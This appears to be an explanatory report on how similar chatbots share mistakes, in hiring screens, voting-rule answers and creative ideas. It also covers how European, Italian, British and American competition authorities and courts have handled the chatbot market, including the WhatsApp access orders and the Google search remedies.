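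A second chatbot is a useful fallback only if it fails at different times from the first. If each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If they depend on the same model or cloud company, one fault can stop both, and they may be down together for most of the 88 hours. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which runs on Claude, would be a poor fallback for Claude. Similarly, a second chatbot doesn't help with wrong answers if it makes the same mistakes, and users often don't notice mistakes the way they notice outages.

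### When many employers use one model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share important parts. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop.

Hiring is the usual example. Suppose five employers screen applications with AI, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If all five use one model and share its errors, the chance is one in ten.

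*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) defines outcome homogenization as the same people or groups getting a bad result from every decision-maker. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data between algorithms reliably increased it, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt to their own uses, because much depended on the method of adaptation.

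Real chatbots fall somewhere between making identical judgments and making unrelated ones. Kim and colleagues, who measured how often models make the same mistakes, also simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms shared one model, 75% would get none. When the firms used a variety of models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, about 20% got none, roughly as many as with five or six firms whose judgments were unrelated.

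Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% is not a count of mistakes. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and today's may be more alike, since the simulation left out somewhat more people when every firm used the newest models tested.

### Do more people miss out?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think critics have exaggerated the harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that examples like the one with five employers assume that a firm hires everyone its program approves. One firm's runner-up can still be the next firm's first choice. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking.

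Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. If every available algorithm were extremely biased against one group or another, a shared one would leave some group with no jobs, while a mixture might give each group a few. But if no algorithm had such a bias, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, while a mixture still could by chance. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one ranking determines every outcome.

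A shared model can even help some applicants. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm had one job to fill. People who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. A shared model therefore favours people who don't have time to apply to many firms.

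The reply that the number of jobs is fixed is convincing for hiring, but it does not apply to a chatbot's answers, because one person getting a correct answer does not prevent anyone else from getting it. If five chatbots make the same mistake about a tax rule, a person who asks all five is worse off and nobody else benefits.

### How a better program can lead to worse hiring

Raghavan had earlier helped make the best-known case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), he and Kleinberg proved that two firms can each be right to adopt the same, more accurate algorithm and yet together hire worse people than if neither had used it.

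In a simplified version of their model, two firms each have one job to fill, and three applicants would be worth $100,000, $60,000 and $20,000 a year to either firm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the top applicant on its ranking who is still available. A ranking is either correct or puts the best applicant last. Each firm's own managers make that mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A program that both firms can buy makes it only 5% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

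| | Rival uses its managers | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its managers | $78,400 | $76,600 |
| Firm uses the program | $82,600 | $78,000 |

Each firm does better with the program whatever its rival does, so both buy it and get $78,000 each. If both had kept their managers, each would have got $78,400. When the firms judge separately, one can hire an excellent applicant the other overlooked, so both miss that applicant only 4% of the time. When both use the program, they both miss the applicant 5% of the time.

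The loss in this example is small, and another kind of mistake would reverse the result. Suppose a bad ranking puts the weakest applicant first, and each of two sets of managers makes this mistake 20% of the time. One of them would hire that applicant 36% of the time if they judged separately, but 20% of the time if they shared a ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof therefore requires that when two rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second.

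Later work has mostly made the problem look manageable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms do much better if they account for rivals interviewing the same high scorers instead of just following the scores. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms that used language models made their worst hires when they all shared one model and their best when they used each developer's newest model. The newest models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected ones, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

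### A second opinion from a similar source

People who doubt a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot the same question. This works less well if both make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and every question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent, the second chatbot will repeat only about one of the first one's 20 wrong answers. A user who investigates every disagreement will catch the other 19.

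If the second chatbot instead fails on half of the questions that the first got wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it will repeat six of the first chatbot's 20 wrong answers. The 60% is the average for pairs of models on one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, while the half is an assumption. When the two chatbots agree, their answer will be wrong about 8% of the time instead of 2%. Asking a second chatbot is still worthwhile, since one alone is wrong 20% of the time, but their agreement is much less reassuring than it seems.

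Asking one chatbot to check another's answers has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Judges often overrated models from their own company even more. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so a user who asks a weaker chatbot to check a stronger one may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

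### Questions about voting

Voting rules are a good test of both problems because they have definite answers, vary between US states and change often. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation. In June 2026, the researchers asked the free default models of six companies 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in both English and Spanish. An answer passed only if it was accurate, up to date and complete enough for a voter to act on.

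| Model | Passed, English | Passed, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60% to 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

With 150 answers per model in each language, chance could explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini in English, and the order of the other four models. Chance could not easily explain the gap of at least 18 points between those two and the other four. Most of the failed answers were incomplete, but 12% of all English answers were outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November.

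Choosing another chatbot would have helped voters in some states much more than in others. In Ohio the best model passed 83% of the time and the worst 30%, and in North Carolina the figures were 87% and 27%. In Arizona no model passed more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models differed in capability in Ohio and North Carolina, while in Arizona they all lacked current information that was easy to find.

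A second chatbot can repeat the first one's mistake, as a question about voting in Arizona showed. Voters there whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match must confirm it by a deadline, which for the 2026 election was Sunday 8 November, five calendar days after Election Day. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days, which would have ended on Tuesday 10 November. A voter who asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would have got the same wrong deadline from all three and could have tried to confirm the signature two days late.

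All six models also gave an outdated answer in at least one language about postal ballots in Pennsylvania, where a 2025 court ruling had established that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could not by itself disqualify a ballot. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier test in which four of five chatbots gave the same wrong answer about registering to vote in Nevada.

The models did better with false claims about elections, rejecting about nine in ten. But only Grok, which was mediocre on voting rules, rejected a misleading claim about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina. On that question, users of the other five chatbots would have gained by switching to Grok.

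These results may exaggerate the problem, because de la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes or disputes and asked each question only once. They tested Meta's chatbot by hand and the others through a developer interface, which may lack safeguards that the apps have. OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the nonprofit Democracy Works to improve their election answers, and the June test may not fully reflect those improvements.

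Other tests found very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers in autumn 2025, and in none of either a few months later. The later round covered three states instead of six, so the two rounds are not fully comparable. Many answers were also incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. A test by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Error rates depend heavily on the questions, so comparisons between chatbots within one test are more useful than any single rate.

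### Fewer ideas in circulation

When a request has no right answer, similarity harms groups more than individuals because it reduces the variety of what the group produces. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, and less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote unaided.

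All the ideas came from one model, so the experiment can't show whether writers would regain the variety by using different chatbots. The later comparisons by Davey and colleagues suggest they would regain only part of it. If 30 students each asked a chatbot for a metaphor about time to use in a poem, and 80% of the answers mentioned a river, about 24 of the poems would have a river in them. Dividing the class between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would probably change that number very little.

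Some people do have a reason to avoid the obvious answer. For example, the Italian restaurants whose posts grew more varied during the ChatGPT ban also got more attention from customers. Kim and colleagues cite Raghavan's model of such competition, in which players gain from being both accurate and different from their competitors. A player may do better with an AI model that rivals don't use, or with more random answers, than with the most accurate AI model. Someone writing a birthday card has no such incentive, because the recipient won't see the cards sent to other people.

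Shared advice could also narrow what people regard as normal. Patel and colleagues found that models give more uniform answers than people about what is legally reasonable, and they note that courts may judge reasonableness partly by what people commonly do. If most landlords and tenants asked a chatbot how much notice to give before a visit, the notice period it usually suggested could become common practice and then influence the legal standard. That might prevent some arguments, but it would give a few companies' models an influence over the law that nobody chose. These effects on practice and law are speculation, since Patel and colleagues measured only the answers.

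Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of variety more seriously than the exclusion of applicants. A single algorithm tends to favour familiar options over uncertain ones, so nobody finds out whether an unfamiliar option would have been better. If five drug companies asked similar models which molecule to test first, they might all begin with the same one. In principle, one system that combines several algorithms could do at least as well as the separate ones, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build it.

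### Who chooses the chatbot?

People often do not choose the chatbots that affect them. Job applicants have no say in an employer's screening software. Hedden and Raghavan describe the case of Kyle Behm, whose applications failed repeatedly before he learned that the firms were all using the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Employees and students usually get whichever assistant their organisation has bought, and a phone or messaging app comes with its maker's own.

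Google's AI summaries reach people who never decided to use a chatbot. States United cites a survey in which 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries above their search results. In early February 2026, partway through the study, Google began replacing the summaries with plain lists of links for many election questions, a change users did not choose either. Before the change, 55.6% of the answers mentioned the state's official election website, and none of the lists did. The lists contained more links but no explanation of which to trust.

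When chatbots are alike, users lose less by having someone else choose for them. If ChatGPT and Gemini are equally good at explaining algebra, students lose little when their school pays for only one. Users lose more where the products differ. Based on the June figures, a Spanish speaker who asks Meta's assistant about voting because it is already in WhatsApp would get a complete and accurate answer less than half as often as with GPT-5.5.

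Organisations that choose for others also have little reason to consider what everyone else is using. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each firm is right to buy the program, and neither bears the harm it does to the other. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms share one. Auditing one employer at a time would miss the problem in the five-employer example, because each employer wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants whether or not the others reject the same people.

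## What have competition authorities and courts done about it?

No competition law forbids rivals from selling similar products. Similarity matters in law mainly because authorities use it to decide which products compete with one another. Those products make up the market, and a company's share of it strongly influences whether a court will treat the company as dominant.

### Where does the chatbot market begin and end?

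Authorities usually start with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one company owned a group of products and raised prices by a small but lasting amount, usually 5% to 10%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would switch to products outside the group, the group is too narrow. The authority then adds the closest substitute and tries again.

Suppose the company keeps a fraction $m$ of the price after paying to serve a customer, and raises the price by a fraction $t$. Each customer who stays now brings in $m+t$ instead of $m$, so the rise pays as long as the share of customers who leave is below

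$$L=\frac{t}{t+m}.$$

If a $20 plan costs $3 a month to serve, $m$ is 0.85. A 5% price rise is then profitable only if fewer than 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%, of subscribers leave.

The survey by Awan and colleagues asked about a 25% price rise, for which $L$ is about 23%. Of the 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 24 (35%) said they would leave it, so on these figures ChatGPT alone is too narrow a market. If one company owned every chatbot, the 14 who planned to move to a competitor would face the same rise there. If they all stayed and paid, the company would lose only the 10 who would give up AI (14%), and the rise would be profitable. But another 15 said they would downgrade, and if they all chose a free plan, the loss would reach 36% and the rise would be unprofitable. Whether paid chatbots form a market of their own therefore depends on how good the free plans are. A survey of 69 enthusiasts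 can't settle that, but an authority with better data would face the same question.

The test doesn't work for free products, because a 5% increase on a price of zero is still zero. Some economists replace the price rise with a small, lasting fall in quality, such as more adverts or tighter usage limits. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidance on market definition, officials should look at what a free product does, what people use it for, and what stops them from switching.

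Similarity can help or hurt a company in competition cases. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are close substitutes, the market is wider and each company's share is smaller, which makes it harder to prove that any of them is dominant. But similarity also makes a merger harder to defend, because a deal between close rivals removes more competition than one between distant rivals. Authorities also worry that a few sellers of similar products will keep prices high without any agreement. In both the United States and the EU, charging the same price as a rival is legal unless the companies agreed to do it, so three subscriptions priced at $20 don't break the law by themselves. Blocking mergers is the main way to stop this kind of pricing from getting worse.

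### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The most detailed official description of the chatbot market comes from Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, in a case about Meta. Meta began building its Meta AI assistant into WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. On 15 October it changed the terms of the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to message customers from their own systems, to ban providers whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant. A restaurant could still use a bot to take orders, and Meta AI could stay, but ChatGPT had to leave by 15 January 2026.

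The AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy. In its decision of 22 December, AGCM (2025) defined the chatbot market by what the products do, without a price test. It included every service that answers general questions and offers varied help, and it treated the whole European Economic Area as one market because products and prices are much the same across it. It also relied on the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that a new market doesn't need exact boundaries as long as an authority can identify it.

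The AGCM's market definition includes companies that offer chatbots built on other developers' models, such as Luzia, from the Spanish company Elcano, and Poke, from the Californian start-up Interaction. The AGCM valued these chatbots because they widen the choice of services. By its reasoning, a new brand on an existing model adds to competition, even if a rival's answers come from the same model.

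WhatsApp had between 250 and 500 million monthly users in the EU, and more than 80% of Italians used it. Whether losing access to them would hurt a chatbot depended on how easily its users would follow it elsewhere. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, Luzia's monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. OpenAI told the AGCM that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that very few downloaded the app when encouraged to. Both companies wanted the order, so they had a reason to stress these figures. The evidence is still striking, because the Luzia app and Luzia on WhatsApp were nearly the same product. If users won't follow a chatbot they already like to a new app, they are unlikely to seek out a rival that is only as good.

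Meta replied that WhatsApp is only one app on a phone, that users can switch between chatbots at little or no cost, and that many people use several. It added that ChatGPT and Gemini received 98% of web traffic to chatbots, and that Gemini, Claude and Grok had never been on WhatsApp. Those facts show that a company can succeed without WhatsApp, but two chatbots receiving 98% of traffic is weak evidence of open competition. Meta also said that chatbots strained its systems. The AGCM answered that rivals' messages made up less than 1% of the 150 billion that people send on WhatsApp each day, and that Meta had produced no real evidence of the strain.

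The AGCM also quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had told investors that people can simply switch apps while the experience is not personal, but that an assistant that remembers its user's conversations would start to stand out. Officials read this as a plan to raise switching costs. His remark can equally describe a better product, and the two are hard to separate because memory that makes an assistant more useful also makes it harder to leave.

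### The European Commission steps in

The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. On 4 March 2026, Meta let rivals back on to WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission provisionally found that the fee amounted to the same ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms and threatened fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or until the investigation ends.

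Meta said it would appeal, and complained that regulators were letting OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free. The complaint is fair about OpenAI's size but weaker about free use, since Meta itself had made such messages free in November 2024 and OpenAI had offered to help pay for the infrastructure.

The Commission has rarely acted this early. *Reaching tipping point*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that the Commission had used its power to impose interim measures only once since 2004, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. It also imposed them on the data company IMS Health in 2001, but the EU court suspended them within months, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*.

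The final outcome may depend on whether WhatsApp access has to be indispensable to rivals. Under older case law, a dominant company must share its infrastructure only if rivals can't do without it, and Steptoe thinks the Commission will have to show that WhatsApp access is indispensable and not just attractive. That would be difficult, because Gemini and Claude grew without it. But in the Android Auto case, the court held that refusing access can be illegal even if the platform is not indispensable, provided that the owner did not build it only for its own use and that access makes the rival's product more appealing. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a legal blog post, argues that Meta built the interface for outside companies and therefore has to let rivals in. Meta says it built the interface for businesses to talk to their customers and never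 meant it for general chatbots.

A month later, the Commission turned to Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms once the Commission has designated them. On 16 July 2026 it told Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android's functions as Gemini has, mostly by 1 August 2027, according to Hausfeld. Officials thought Google's position on phones made Gemini uniquely well placed to become the leading mobile assistant. The act also covers virtual assistants, but by September 2026 the Commission had not designated any (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The strictest European rules therefore apply to platforms that carry chatbots but not to ChatGPT itself.

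### The ruling against Google in the United States

The most important American decision for chatbots came from a case about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, D.C., found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. He ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025.

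Mehta thought chatbots had not replaced search engines, so he did not count them as part of the search market. But he saw them as the most serious threat to Google in decades and wanted to stop it from using the same tactics again. His restrictions therefore cover the Gemini app as well as Search, Chrome and Google Assistant. Google may not:

- make a phone maker install Gemini in order to get the Play app store or another Google app;
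- make payments for placing one of these apps depend on placing another;
- make payments depend on keeping an app in place for more than a year;
- stop a partner from offering a rival search engine, browser or AI product on the same device.

Google can still pay for default placement, and Judge Mehta refused to make it sell Chrome or show users a choice of search engines. He did order it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. Both sides have appealed the ruling. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI developers, including Anthropic, but withdrew that demand in March 2025.

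The judgment allows large deals, such as Apple's choice of Gemini for its next models four months later. Mehta banned exclusive arrangements, but a company can still choose to use only one supplier without an exclusive contract.

### xAI against Apple and OpenAI

Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, and the suit alleged that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026, and neither side disclosed the settlement terms. The court later refused to show the terms to OpenAI because they were not relevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI,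 Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The claims against OpenAI continue.

That case could give an American court its first chance to decide how large ChatGPT's share is. The complaint alleged 80% or more. In a 1945 judgment against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly not enough. ChatGPT's share was still above 80% by sessions in September 2026, but its share by users had fallen to about 46% in May. OpenAI will presumably want to count users and to include search engines in the market. xAI needs a market that excludes Google Search but includes Grok as a close enough substitute for ChatGPT to be harmed by being shut out.

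### Cloud partnerships

Authorities have also examined cloud companies' investments in AI developers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, based on documents the FTC had compelled the companies to hand over. The staff found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue or profits, some consultation or control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for rivals to get computing power and engineers, make it harder for the developers to change cloud provider, and give the investors access to sensitive information. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

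Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began studying foundation models in 2023. By April 2024 it had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It was concerned that these companies could control the inputs needed to build models, use their existing products to steer customers, and strengthen both positions through partnerships.

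The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) investigations of individual deals ended without action. In 2024, the CMA decided that it had no power to review Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic as a merger. In March 2025, it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Merger law was written for companies that buy one another, and a minority stake combined with a cloud contract can reduce competition without meeting the legal definition of a merger. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google a special status in search that allows the regulator to impose rules on the company. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant for now.

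### Is it too early to intervene?

People who favour early action mostly fear that the market will settle before authorities finish investigating it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) that established technology companies have a distinct advantage in producing large models and can use their existing power to hold rivals back. The lock-in that Fideres expects among business customers is another reason to act early. Teresa Ribera, who leads the Commission's competition work, made a similar case for the WhatsApp order, saying that competition in fast-moving markets can be lost long before a final decision.

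On the other side, the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, told the European Commission in 2024 that generative AI was already competitive. Its best argument is that Google and Meta held far more data than anyone else, yet a start-up with neither a search engine nor a social network launched the leading chatbot. ICLE also warned that acting against hypothetical harms can discourage the investment that brings in new rivals. Later events partly support its view, because DeepSeek and Claude grew quickly and ChatGPT's share fell sharply without a court order.

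CSET's side can reply that much of what ChatGPT lost went to Google, and that Anthropic grew with money and computing power from Amazon and Google. Neither is the kind of independent entry that would reassure someone worried about the largest technology companies. ICLE's side can answer that owning a distribution network has often failed to bring in users. Copilot gained little from being in Windows, and many people who tried Meta AI soon gave it up. But a platform can shut rivals out even if its own chatbot fails. Luzia, for example, was worse off for losing users whether or not they stayed with Meta AI.

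Part of the disagreement is about which mistake would cost more. Let $p$ be the chance that a practice would do lasting harm, $H$ the size of that harm, and $C$ the cost of an order that turns out to be unnecessary. If the order would prevent the harm, acting early is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C.$$

If $H$ is 100 and $C$ is 10, acting is right even at a 10% chance of harm (10 against 9). If $C$ is 40, the chance has to be nearly 29%. Nobody can measure these numbers for chatbots, but the inequality shows why some early steps are easier to defend than others. Meta can charge for WhatsApp access again if it wins, so $C$ is fairly small, while a start-up that closes while the case is pending won't come back. Forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic would have been much harder to undo. ICLE's warning applies more strongly to that kind of remedy and to broad rules written before anyone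 knows which products will matter.

### What could the remedies change?

Most of the proposed remedies deal with concentration. None was designed to make chatbots less alike, and one could make them more so.

| Remedy | Effect on concentration | Effect on similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data and memory between chatbots | Makes it easier to leave the leader | Little; memory becomes a weaker source of difference |
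| Equal access to WhatsApp or Android | Helps companies without a platform of their own | More brands, perhaps on the same few models |
| Choice screens | Probably small | None |
| Limits on exclusive distribution deals | Keep defaults open to rivals | None directly |
| Limits on exclusive data deals | Help newcomers train good models | May make models more alike |

Portability matters most where chatbots already give similar answers, because users then stay mainly for the information the chatbot has about them. EU data protection law already gives people the right to move data they have provided from one service to another. That right probably does not cover a chatbot's inferences about a user, such as "prefers short answers" or "is anxious about money", which may be the most useful data. The right is also of little use without a common format, because a rival has to be able to read the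 data. For businesses, portability would also have to cover agents and connectors.

Access rules address the problem shown in the Luzia figures, and the evidence for them is stronger than for the other remedies. They do little to make chatbots less alike, because many of the new assistants would probably run on the leading developers' models.

Choice screens have a poor record. Google began offering Android users in Europe a choice of search engines after a Commission decision in 2018, and it still handles about nine in ten European searches. A screen listing eight chatbots would probably favour ChatGPT, the name most people know, particularly if users saw no difference between the rest. It might still help a person who already wants Claude and can't find the setting to choose it.

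Limits on exclusive deals have the clearest legal basis, and Mehta's ruling shows that a court can write them narrowly. They leave the richest bidder with an advantage, because Google may still pay for a default every year. Exclusive deals for training data are harder to judge. If only one developer could train on a newspaper's archive, newcomers would be at a disadvantage, but that developer's model would have information that others lacked. A rule that opened the archive to everybody would help small developers catch up, but it would also remove one of the few ways their models might differ from the leaders'.

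Competition law could protect variety indirectly, by stopping a leading developer from buying one with an unusual model or approach. European and American authorities both recognise that a merger can reduce choice and innovation as well as raise prices. They have no comparable way to make an independent company's chatbot more original. Other policies, such as public funding for new kinds of training data, would have to do that.

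Some proposals made for reasons other than competition would reduce the number of rivals. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They were concerned about security and also want to build up American open models. The two highest-scoring downloadable models on Artificial Analysis' index in October, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, were both Chinese. A federal contractor could still use cheap American models such as Meta's Muse Ember, which scores higher than either. But a contractor that needs to run a model on its own computers, beyond the control of any AI developer, would lose its strongest options until American open models caught up.
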